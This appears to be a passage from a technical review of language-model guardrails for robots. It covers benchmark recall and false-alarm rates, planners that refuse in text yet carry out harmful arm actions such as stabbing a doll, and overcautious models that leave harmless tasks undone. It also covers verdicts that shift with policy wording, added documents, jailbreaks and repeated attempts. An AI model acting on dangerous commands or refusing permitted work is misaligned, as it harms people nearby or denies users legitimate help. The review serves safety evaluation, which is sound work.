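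*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guard models on 79,331 text samples from four existing datasets. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall at 84.0%. Two larger models, Llama Guard with 12 billion parameters and GPT-OSS Safeguard with 20 billion, missed up to 75% of the unsafe samples. The study treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than blocking harmless content. However, a model can also achieve high recall through a low threshold for flagging text, even if its judgement is poor. Qwen Guard's lead is also weak evidence of how well it would detect physical danger. On Chen and colleagues' robot plans, an 8-billion-parameter guard from the Qwen family caught about 22% of the unsafe plans, hardly more than Llama Guard 4's 19%.

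Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on 7,232 prompts from three datasets at temperature 0. The company worked with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested, but describes its analysis as independent. Some models caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones, while others did the opposite. Artificial Analysis concludes that the right choice depends on which error is worse.

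Its headline score, the average F1 over the three datasets, is hard to interpret because F1 depends on the base rate. In XSTest, one of the datasets, 44% of the prompts are unsafe, whereas in ToxicChat about 7% are toxic. A guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would have an F1 of about 89% on XSTest and 56% on ToxicChat. The instructions also differed between models, because each guard ran in the way its developer documents. This is fair to the developers, but it compares whole products rather than models given the same check.

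Rankings also change with the subject of the text. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on eight subjects, using safety rules from more than 150 policy documents. They balanced the test set by pairing unsafe examples with safe ones on the same topic. If half the examples in each subject are unsafe, the published recall (r) and F1 give a false positive rate of 2r/F1 − 1 − r. Each cell of this table shows recall, then the estimated false positive rate.

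| Guard model | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36% / 10% | 83% / 74% | 87% / 92% | 36% / 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 44% / 45% | 45% / 46% | 47% / 48% | 52% / 56% |
| WildGuard | 85% / 39% | 77% / 1% | 64% / 3% | 50% / 33% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82% / 48% | 86% / 4% | 74% / 11% | 55% / 17% |

Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall of all 19 models in law, but the estimate suggests that it flagged nearly every text on that subject, safe or not. The smallest Llama Guard 3 had a steadier F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version and beat it in code generation, 50.0% to 13.8%. But its recall and false positive rate are about equal in every subject, as they would be if it flagged texts at random. Even the stronger guards varied greatly between subjects. Granite Guardian blocked roughly half of the safe social media messages and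 about one in twenty-five of the safe finance texts.

If a guard's operating point moves this far between finance and social media, a builder cannot assume that it will stay the same for text about physical tasks, such as handling hot pans or open bottles. None of the eight subjects covers such tasks.

### Models released in the second half of 2026

Most robot tests of the latest models have the model control the robot and record whether it refuses a dangerous instruction. They measure a planner's refusals rather than a guardrail's verdicts, and a small experiment shows that the two can differ widely. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm and gave it dangerous instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket". The model refused in none of 15 trials and completed the harmful task in four. When Grover showed the same model the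 opening camera pictures and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 dangerous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones.

GPT-6 Astra made no errors when used as a check, whereas GPT-4o had deferred on nearly half of the safe commands in the SafeGate benchmark. This is weak evidence of progress because Grover used only three tasks, and each instruction named the dangerous object and a place where a child or a pet would reach it. Even with 15 correct answers out of 15, the true recall could be as low as 80%.

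*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks with hazards that the instruction does not reveal. In one task, a colleague asks the robot to put everything that needs cooling into the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is reserved for reagents. The tasks came in several forms. At one end of the range, the model answered a written question about what a robot should do, and at the other it controlled a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator urged it to go ahead, up to three times.

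The written question is the form closest to a guardrail's work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the dangerous action in 2% of those episodes, Kimi K3 in 12% and Qwen3.8-27B in 42%. When these three models controlled the arm, they chose it in 80%, 80% and 90% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every form, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. DeepSeek answered the written questions as safely as the GPT models, so it might have served well as a guardrail that only answers questions, but choosing it as a planner for that reason would have been a serious mistake.

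Alt also ran each task without the hazard, for example with a wooden spoon in place of a knife. When the models controlled the robot, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of these harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. Some of these failures were mechanical, since 37% of the unfinished tasks followed a failed movement or other robot skill. But part of the GPT models' safety seems to come from a low threshold for declining or asking a question. They did one or the other in 84% of the episodes where Alt offered a safe way to carry out a task with a hazard, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 44% and completed the task safely in 53%.

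Tests without harmless tasks cannot reveal this. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five harmful instructions, first as text and then as robot tasks. On a physical robot, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol refused in none of their 201 trials, although they had refused 100% and 76% of the text requests, respectively. The other four models tested on the robot refused in 70 of the 78 trials where the instruction was effectively to stab a baby doll. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which uses four of the same tasks, also reports that these four models refused to harm the doll in most trials.

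The transcripts suggest that some of the difference came from visual recognition. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, and both Sol models described it in terms such as "a white bag-like object". Better safety training would not help when a model mistakes the doll for a bag. The training did seem to be at fault in other trials, where GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly three times and stabbed it anyway.

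### What alignment training explains

To measure the effect of alignment training, researchers would have to take one base model, train copies with and without that stage, and give all the copies the same check on safe and unsafe commands. The comparisons between GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models can't isolate this effect, because the models differ in size, architecture, data, vision and every stage of training, and their developers publish little about most of these. Some companies also run separate safety filters in front of their models. Alt counted answers that such filters blocked as refusals, so a low rate of dangerous actions could partly reflect the filter rather than the model, and a builder would not get that filter with another service.

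Chen and colleagues did hold the base model fixed, but they varied training on the guardrail's own task rather than general alignment training. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is small enough for quick checks, on 13,692 labelled plans. By the same conversion as before, recall barely moved, from about 79% to 77%, while the false positive rate fell from about 64% to 19%. Separation rose from 0.4 to 1.6. Further training, in which the small model learned from a larger one, raised recall to 82% with a false positive rate of 18%. Almost all of the gain was in separation, as it was when Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts. On this test set, the small model was then about as skilled as GPT-5.5.

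The right kind of labelled examples can thus teach a model to recognise danger, but this is weak evidence of what happens when a company trains a general assistant to decline harmful requests. The closest evidence is still the experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which training moved a model's threshold for approving tools but hardly changed its skill. Alt's related hypothesis is that dangerous actions by DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen may have risen sharply because developers train safety mainly on conversations, so it weakens in a control loop. The makers of the GPT and Claude models may have covered more kinds of work. Alt adds that outside tests cannot confirm this explanation.

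*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks in which some workable plans are dangerous. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife near a child and should put it in a drawer rather than on the table. A program checked each plan against fixed danger conditions, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgement. Among the five models that produced workable plans for more than 90% of the tasks, the share of those plans that were safe ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

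Neither size nor reasoning accounts for the spread. Across 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of tasks in which the model avoided danger, whether or not its plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised this share from 46.4% to 56.7%, but the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models completed fewer tasks safely than the standard versions. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger in 71% to 81% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a combination of proprietary training and reasoning produced these scores, but say they cannot identify the cause because the training is secret.

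*EMBGuard* reports similar results for single actions. On 329 real-world pictures, each paired with a proposed action, Qwen3-VL models spotted risk with 47.2% accuracy at 2 billion parameters and 49.5% at 235 billion. The gap was wider on generated pictures, where the larger model scored 71.3% and the smaller one 59.4%. A builder who pays for a bigger model may therefore get very little improvement in safety verdicts.

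### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Alignment training may inadvertently teach models to react to alarming words instead of actual danger. This would be a serious problem for a kitchen robot, since many of its harmless tasks involve knives, flames and bleach.

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models, the newest from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, whether online comments that people had judged benign were toxic. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments that contained offensive terms than of those that did not. Larger models generally made fewer such errors than smaller ones of the same kind.

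A list of exempt words would not eliminate the over-blocking, however, because about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo made similar errors, flagging the bare comment "Yes you are." In one dataset, comments without offensive terms outnumbered the others by about 21 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produced many false alarms. When the team asked a model to imagine the setting of a wrongly flagged comment, it tended to bring in subjects such as politics and conspiracy. Adding a topic in front of a comment also changed how often models flagged it.

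*SayDo* contains a physical counterpart. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to complete 32% of the harmless laboratory tasks but only 4% of the harmless household ones, and GPT-6 Astra failed to complete 41% and 6%. In most of these cases, the task was to dispose of a harmless liquid, and the model stopped to ask where the waste should go. Alt considers some of this caution defensible, because a realistic laboratory is rarely free of hazards. Testing the same models only on household tasks would have revealed little of it.

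## Experiments that keep the model and change the prompt, the policy or the context

A builder who has chosen a checking model still has to write its safety policy and decide how to present each plan and what other context to give the model. Only some changes to this material should change a verdict. Suppose an adult tells a robot, "Pass me the kitchen knife so I can open this parcel." The home policy lets the robot hand a knife only to an adult who is preparing food.

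| What the builder changes | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unsafe |
| Moves the exception to the start of the home policy | Unsafe |
| Adds an encyclopedia passage about knives | Unsafe |
| Switches to a workshop policy, which lets the robot hand a knife to any adult, handle first | Safe |

A model that blocks every command containing the word "knife" gets three of the four verdicts right and would look stable to a researcher who only reworded the policy. A model whose verdict changes with every edit might get the workshop verdict right by accident. To tell a good checking model from either of these, a tester has to make both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not.

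Most of the experiments on this question tested scoring models, which are language models that researchers use to grade test results. A scoring model's task is close to a guardrail's, since it reads a text and a definition of harm and returns a verdict. But the texts were mostly chat messages, and none of the experiments below used robot plans.

### The style of the text

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People then relabelled the rewritten replies, and their labels matched the originals for at least 99% of them, so the change in style had hardly affected which replies were harmful. Four safety classifiers judged each version at temperature 0. This table gives their recall and false positive rate for the original replies and the stories, and the separation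 and threshold position calculated from those rates.

| Classifier | Original | As stories | Separation | Threshold position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% / 22% | 64% / 14% | 1.9 → 1.4 | −0.2 → 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 30% / 4% | 1.3 → 1.2 | 0.6 → 1.1 |
| WildGuard | 98% / 12% | 88% / 6% | 3.2 → 2.7 | −0.4 → 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% / 12% | 98% / 18% | 2.9 → 3.0 | −0.3 → −0.6 |

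The largest change was in the classifier released with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it missed, rose from 12% to 36%. This increase is 12 replies out of 50, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Storytelling mainly shifted the classifiers' thresholds. Three classifiers flagged fewer replies of both kinds, while Llama Guard 3 flagged more of both. The HarmBench classifier and WildGuard also seem to have distinguished the two kinds less well, but each reply accounts for two percentage points and the calculated separations are rough. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

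A robot plan made of fixed commands such as `goto(kitchen)` can't vary much in style, but a guardrail that reads the planner's prose is more exposed to differences in style. If the effect carries over to robot guardrails, replacing the planner with one that writes differently could change the guardrail's recall even if the guardrail itself stays the same.

### The same policy in other words

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a scoring prompt that all used the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six chatbots' replies to 400 harmful requests with each version. It rated 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful under one version and 37.5% under another.

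Zhang deliberately varied whether the model broke a reply into separate claims and whether the prompt gave it an expert role. Phrasing mattered more than either, since prompts that matched on both still produced rates up to 20.1 points apart. Among the prompts with a role, the strictest used "seasoned content safety specialist" and milder ones used "senior AI safety evaluator".

These figures probably overstate the danger for a robot. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, and the share of them marked harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across the twelve prompts. In every other category, the share varied by at most 5.4 points. It is often unclear whether a paraphrase of a song infringes copyright, but household guardrails do not have to decide that. Zhang also had no human labels to show which wording gave the right verdicts, and did not repeat the prompts to measure how often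 a verdict changes when the wording stays the same.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured that ordinary variation first. They gave each model the identical prompt three times at temperature 0 and counted how often two runs disagreed. They then reworded the policy and subtracted:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a repeat

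The models judged records of software agents' actions. These records are closer to a robot's plan than chat text is, although the agents acted only on computers.

The team also checked that the rewordings were equivalent to the original policy. A language model rearranged the policy's sentences, swapped words of equal force (such as "must not" for "is prohibited from") or moved the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators compared each rewording with the original on six points: how strictly the policy binds, what it covers, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default decision, and how much risk counts as a violation. A rewording passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed too.

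| Model | Changed on a repeat | Excess, all equivalent rewordings | Excess, exceptions moved | Changed under a more lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each type of rewording, but it changed nearly as many when the input was identical. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions had the largest effect. A builder who tidied the knife policy by listing its exceptions first could therefore change these models' verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash was most affected by rearranged sentences, with an excess of 10.4% over its rate for identical inputs.

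GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model in the test, showed no excess flips, which is encouraging but rests on 200 records. Weng and colleagues still rate the model as fragile, partly because 31% of its flips occurred after equivalent rewordings of the policy on cases they class as clear. But they did not subtract ordinary variation from that percentage, and since the model showed no excess, ordinary variation may explain those flips.

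The small models also flipped on clear cases, which made up between 18% and 43% of their flips after equivalent rewordings. Each model still had some excess flips when the team looked at clear cases alone. However, a flip is not always a new error, and in the team's own example the rewording seems to have corrected the verdict. An agent correctly refuses an illegal request, and the model calls this unsafe on every run until the team moves the exceptions to the front, after which it answers "safe".

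A model that is steady under one policy may not be steady under another. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four small models under the first policy and the largest under a second. Adding version numbers and review notes, which have no bearing on safety, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway if the same prompt had been run again, but a builder who adds an audit date to a policy should still retest the guardrail.

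### Evidence that wording matters less

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the prompt they gave GPT-4o for scoring the harmfulness of chatbot output from 0 to 1. Scores from the original and paraphrased prompts had a correlation of 0.91 when GPT-4o scored only the chatbot's final response, 0.67 when it scored the full output, and 0.58 when it scored only the reasoning. Hu and colleagues treat all three as signs of consistency, which seems generous for the last two.

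Scores from two prompt wordings can also correlate highly even when the change in wording affects what a guardrail blocks. If a new wording added 0.2 to every score, the old and new scores would correlate perfectly, but a guardrail that blocked at 0.5 would also block everything that had scored between 0.3 and 0.5 under the old wording.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to testing verdicts. The modified prompt asked for a different output format and told the model, Qwen3.5-397B, to give its reasons first. The model reached the same verdict as with the original prompt on 276 of 300 conversations (92%). Different models given the same conversations agreed with it on 77% to 90%, so here the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The verdicts were about whether a chatbot had agreed with an opinion, which is a very different question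 from whether a plan could hurt someone.

Some apparent sensitivity also comes from crude scoring. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes an argument by Hua and colleagues that rigid answer matching inflates measured sensitivity. A program that accepts only the word "unsafe" would count "not safe" as a failure, even though the judgement is the same. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave many malformed answers to the reworded prompts, and counting those as flips would raise its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

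The lower figure is fairer for a researcher who wants to know how the model judges a plan. A robot builder can't discard the malformed answers so easily, because the robot has to do something when it gets one. If the robot stops, a change of wording that produces more malformed answers will block more harmless commands. If it carries on, some dangerous commands will go unchecked.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tried to rule out noise and loose scoring by giving 25 models two wordings of each instruction, repeating both, and accepting only a small fixed set of answers. On all four tasks, a model's answers agreed less across the two wordings than across repeats of the same wording, but the drop met the team's threshold for practical importance on only two tasks. The drop was largest on the task that asked for a rating from one to five. None of the tasks concerned safety, but a guardrail that asks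 for a danger rating may be more sensitive to wording than one that asks for a choice between two words.

They also warn that subtracting noise can make a bad model look good. A model that often disagrees with itself has little room for further disagreement, so its excess shrinks towards zero. They therefore draw no conclusion about a model on any task where it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

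### A different policy

When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy. The weakest reaction to the lenient policy was about three times the strongest excess after an equivalent rewording. These results don't support the paper's claim that the models react to real changes and rewording with "comparable strength".

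A model can change its verdicts in the right direction but on the wrong cases. The team chose its main sample so that human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard for half of the records from one dataset, compared with about a tenth of the full dataset. If the records in the policy test had the same mix, about half of the verdicts should have changed, which would mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 relaxed its verdicts too often and Claude Haiku 4.5 not often enough.

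Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, set a harder test, with policies that contradict what models learn in safety training. One policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information on five sensitive subjects unsafe, such as a question about where to find help with self-harm. The team gave these policies to 13 models, three of them built for safety judgements, and defined two measures:

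steerability = share of verdicts that change when the policy changes

context-sensitivity = share of verdicts that change when the model receives extra information about the input

On a set of 779 chat prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5% on average. In the knife example, suppose the robot moves from a home to a workshop and 15 of every 100 commands need a new verdict. A model with this average would change about five verdicts. Even if all five changes were correct, it would still judge the other ten commands by the rules for the home.

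The models' accuracy on the ordinary policy also changed by at most 0.02 when the prompt left the policy out. They had probably been applying a boundary learned in training that happened to match the written one. Builders can run the same check by deleting the policy from their own prompts. If the results barely change, good results on ordinary commands are no evidence that the model follows the written policy.

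A general inability to follow instructions does not explain the failure. Most models could follow an absurd policy that only ball sports are unsafe, at least when the prompts were about sport. When the prompts were harmful in the ordinary sense, and therefore safe under this policy, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of them.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to be part of the problem. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but asked the models to sort prompts into "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the policies required. A robot builder could try the same relabelling, but the team warns that a more adaptable model is also more vulnerable to wrong information, so it may follow a badly written workshop policy as readily as a good one.

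The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different things. Weng and colleagues varied how much risk counts as a violation and used many borderline records, whereas Alloula and colleagues asked models to reverse judgements that training had made firm. A workshop policy on knives could resemble either case. A more permissive policy may be enough to change the model's verdict if it treats the danger of knives as a matter of degree, but if training has taught it that handing someone a blade is always dangerous, it may keep blocking the command.

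This matters for guardrails such as CATWAY and RoboGuard, which rely on a model to apply written rules. In RoboGuard, for example, a model that always treats knives as unsafe could write a constraint that is not in the workshop's rules.

### Added explanations and documents

Extra information can help a checking model recognise a hazard. If a family calls its bread knife "Excalibur", a model may miss the hazard in "Pass me Excalibur" unless a note explains the name. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, which were probably unfamiliar to the models. Adding short explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, but gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual prompts, probably because the models could already interpret most of the local terms.

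Models changed their verdicts more often when the prompt contained rare words, as one would hope. But the effect differed between models. The explanations raised GPT-OSS's score by 0.09 and slightly lowered Qwen3's. Models that were more sensitive to context were not consistently more steerable or accurate, so a builder cannot infer any one of these three properties from the others.

Longer and less useful context causes more problems for guardrails. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. She et al. tested how guardrail verdicts change when the guardrail reads those documents too. They gave three Llama Guard models and two GPT-oss models 6,795 harmful questions at temperature 0, with and without five Wikipedia passages attached to each question. The passages were harmless, so adding them should not have changed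 any verdict.

On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least steady, changing 24% of its verdicts. Nine in ten of those changes were for the worse, which implies that its recall fell by about 19 percentage points.

The pattern reversed on 1,569 harmless questions, many worded to sound dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but two-thirds of the changes were corrections. The guardrails were blocking fewer questions of both kinds, as they would if the passages had raised their thresholds for blocking. She and colleagues suggest that models may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

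The flip rates include ordinary run-to-run variation, so some of the smaller ones may be partly noise. But noise would not explain why most of the changes were towards "safe" on both sets of questions.

A single passage caused most of the changes in verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. The passages' relevance had only a modest effect, and even random passages changed verdicts. Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, found that irrelevant explanations hardly affected their models' scores. Their explanations were short, whereas each Wikipedia passage had at least 1,000 characters. They also relied on F1, which can stay the same when some verdicts improve and others get worse.

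When the guardrails judged chatbots' replies instead of users' questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed and the models ranked differently for steadiness, with GPT-oss-20B falling from second to last. A model's record at checking commands may therefore be a poor guide to how it would check finished plans.

Two simple remedies helped little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason at length reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on replies. Telling the models to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in three of the five guardrails that checked questions, but in four of the five a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

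A robot builder could not use that second remedy anyway, because the guardrail needs the description of the scene and any camera picture. A product page attached to the bottle in the bedroom delivery might contain the words "drain cleaner" among several paragraphs of harmless text. Those words should turn the verdict to "unsafe", but the harmless text could push it back towards "safe". The builder would have to run the same labelled commands with the full page, with only the key fact and with neither to find out which effect is stronger.

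## Experiments that repeat the same check at different sampling settings

A guardrail can give different verdicts on the same command, even with the same model, prompt and context, because software often picks the model's words partly at random. Measuring how often this happens requires repeating each input. Larsen did this on a large scale, but measured refusals rather than safety verdicts.

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so changing it gives new draws from the same probabilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full help.

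For each request, Larsen then calculated a stability index:

stability index = runs with the most common label / all runs

If a model refused a request in 15 runs, helped partly in three and helped fully in two, the index is 0.75. An index of 1 means the label never changed. With three possible labels, the index can't fall much below one-third. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. The flip rate is the share of requests whose label changed at least once. It is stricter, because a single odd run in 20 counts as a flip even though the index is 0.95.

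This table gives the flip rates. Each temperature column covers five runs per request, and the last column covers all 20.

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

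All four models flipped more often at temperature 1.0 than at 0, and each had its largest single increase between 0 and 0.3. A builder who chooses a "low" temperature of 0.3 may therefore still get much of the instability.

Flip rates make the models sound more erratic than they were from one run to the next. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 23.6% of requests, but its average stability index was 0.926, so only 7.4% of its runs departed from the usual label for the request. The flip rate also rises with the number of runs. Suppose a guardrail blocks a particular command 95% of the time. The chance of seeing both verdicts in n runs is

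1 − 0.95ⁿ − 0.05ⁿ

which comes to 9.5% for two runs, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Larsen's 27.3% over 20 runs is therefore not comparable with the results of Weng and colleagues, who counted disagreements between pairs of runs.

Larsen also measured how often a single run of Llama 3.1 8B gave the majority label, this time using a larger Llama model to score the responses. Single runs matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Taking the majority of three runs raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. The majority label reflects only what the model does most often, so a model that helped with a dangerous request on every run would score 100%.

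### Which requests changed, and why

The higher temperature did not make the models more compliant on average. Only 3.0% of responses gave full help at temperature 1.0, the lowest share at any setting, although Larsen suspects that some responses at this temperature were too incoherent to be helpful. As theory predicts, a benchmark that reported only average compliance would not have shown the rise in flips.

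The flips were most common among requests whose harm is debatable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 requests about self-harm. The scores from Zhang's twelve prompts also differed most on copyright requests. Larsen's exact percentages are uncertain, because the categories add up to more unstable requests than Larsen reports for any one model. A robot's nearest equivalent to a copyright request might be a command to hand scissors to a ten-year-old, which reasonable people could judge safe or unsafe.

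Part of the variation came from the scoring model, which ran at the service's default temperature of 1.0. Larsen checked this by looking for requests to which a model had given five identical responses at temperature 0, where any difference in labels must have come from the scoring model. Qwen 2.5 had 154 such requests, and the scoring model gave mixed labels on nine of them. If it was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave mixed labels on one of 643 such requests, which would account for one or two of about 45 flips. These are rough estimates, because responses that never vary may be easier to label than others.

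In the same check, even at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's wording differed across the five runs for 82% of the requests, but its label changed for only 9%. Rounding on the graphics processors probably caused the differences in wording.

A guardrail usually has to either allow or block, so flip rates based on Larsen's three labels overstate the problem for a robot builder. The average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as full help, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as a refusal.

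Even the lower figures come from small models deciding how to answer a request, whereas a guardrail judges someone else's command. Larsen gave the models no system prompt, so they had no safety policy to apply, and let them write up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while a guardrail may have to produce only one word. A model can behave very differently in the two roles. In Grover's experiment, GPT-6 Astra attempted every dangerous task as a planner and declined them all as a check. All of Larsen's requests were harmful, so the study did not measure how temperature affects the blocking of safe commands. The percentages are less likely to carry over to guardrails than the general pattern, in which flips become more common as the temperature rises and happen mainly in debatable cases.

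Repeated runs also happen in ordinary use, because people tend to repeat a command when a robot doesn't obey. If a guardrail blocks a dangerous command in 95% of runs and the runs are independent, a person who gives the command three times has a 14% chance of getting it through at least once. Larsen made a similar calculation for the 454 pairs of request and model that produced full help at least once, and found that the median expected number of attempts before full help was two. That median understates how many attempts a reliably refused request would take, because it includes requests that the models usually answered.

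### RoboGuard with and without reasoning

The most relevant evidence from a robot comes from an ablation experiment, which altered parts of RoboGuard to see what each contributed. Ravichandran and colleagues varied whether the checking model, GPT-4o, wrote out its reasoning and whether its temperature was 0 or 0.5. They used jailbreaks to make the planner attempt seven harmful behaviours, such as colliding with a person, on simulated maps of an office building. Each behaviour had ten wordings, which makes 70 attempts per condition.

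The table shows the share of attempts in which unsafe behaviour got past RoboGuard.

| Checking model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 4.3% (3 of 70) | 4.3% (3 of 70) |
| Without reasoning | 12.8% (9 of 70) | 25.7% (18 of 70) |

Ravichandran and colleagues publish only percentages. The counts are inferred from those percentages and the 70 attempts, and they fit closely, although 9 of 70 would normally round to 12.9%.

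Three failures in each condition are too few to support the team's conclusion that raising the temperature does not affect RoboGuard's performance when the model reasons. If the higher temperature had doubled the true failure rate from 4.3% to 8.6%, a test of 70 attempts would still produce three failures or fewer about one time in seven.

The benefit of reasoning is much clearer than the effect of temperature. Across both temperatures, unsafe behaviour got through in 6 of 140 attempts with reasoning and 27 of 140 without it. Without reasoning, it got through 9 times at one temperature and 18 times at the other, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in roughly 9% of such comparisons.

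Even these calculations treat the 70 attempts as independent, which they probably were not. RoboGuard's checking model does not receive the user's instruction, so ten wordings of the same behaviour give it almost the same problem. The maps varied, but if the model tended to omit a rule about doorways, it could fail on several of the ten attempts for the same reason.

The ablation also leaves out safe plans, so the published figures cover only missed dangers. In the team's doorway illustration, removing the reasoning led to both missed dangers and false alarms, and it may have done so here too.

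### Why reasoning might protect against noise

In the RoboGuard test, a higher temperature seemed to worsen the results only for the version without reasoning, even though reasoning in theory gives random word choices more opportunities to change a verdict.

One possible explanation is that reasoning makes the model less likely to be nearly undecided, which is when random draws matter most. If a model has to explicitly consider a person in the corridor, its wording may vary from run to run, but almost every run could still end with a ban on approaching the person. Reasoning adds instability only if different lines of thought lead to different conclusions, as in the bottle example.

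The format of RoboGuard's output may also help. In the sample that Ravichandran and colleagues print, the model lists each constraint, followed by the reason for it, and then joins the constraints into a final formula. A reason that comes after its constraint can't have guided the model in writing that constraint. But the list makes the model deal with the rules and objects one at a time instead of producing the whole formula at once, and the model can still correct a mistake when it writes the final formula.

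A longer list of constraints can also provide a backup, since a plan has to satisfy all of them. Suppose either of two constraints would block a dangerous plan, and the model omits each in 20% of runs. If the omissions are independent, both constraints will be missing in only 4% of runs. A model that only ever listed one of them would let the plan through in 20% of runs.

The ablation cannot separate these explanations, because it removed the list along with the reasoning. The extra text added about 330 tokens per check, 8% more than the version without reasoning used, so a builder could ask for a list of hazards or constraints without adding much delay. Assuming that any model that reasons will be equally steady would be riskier, because some newer models reason for thousands of words and the RoboGuard test did not go above a temperature of 0.5.

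### Tests in which temperature made little difference

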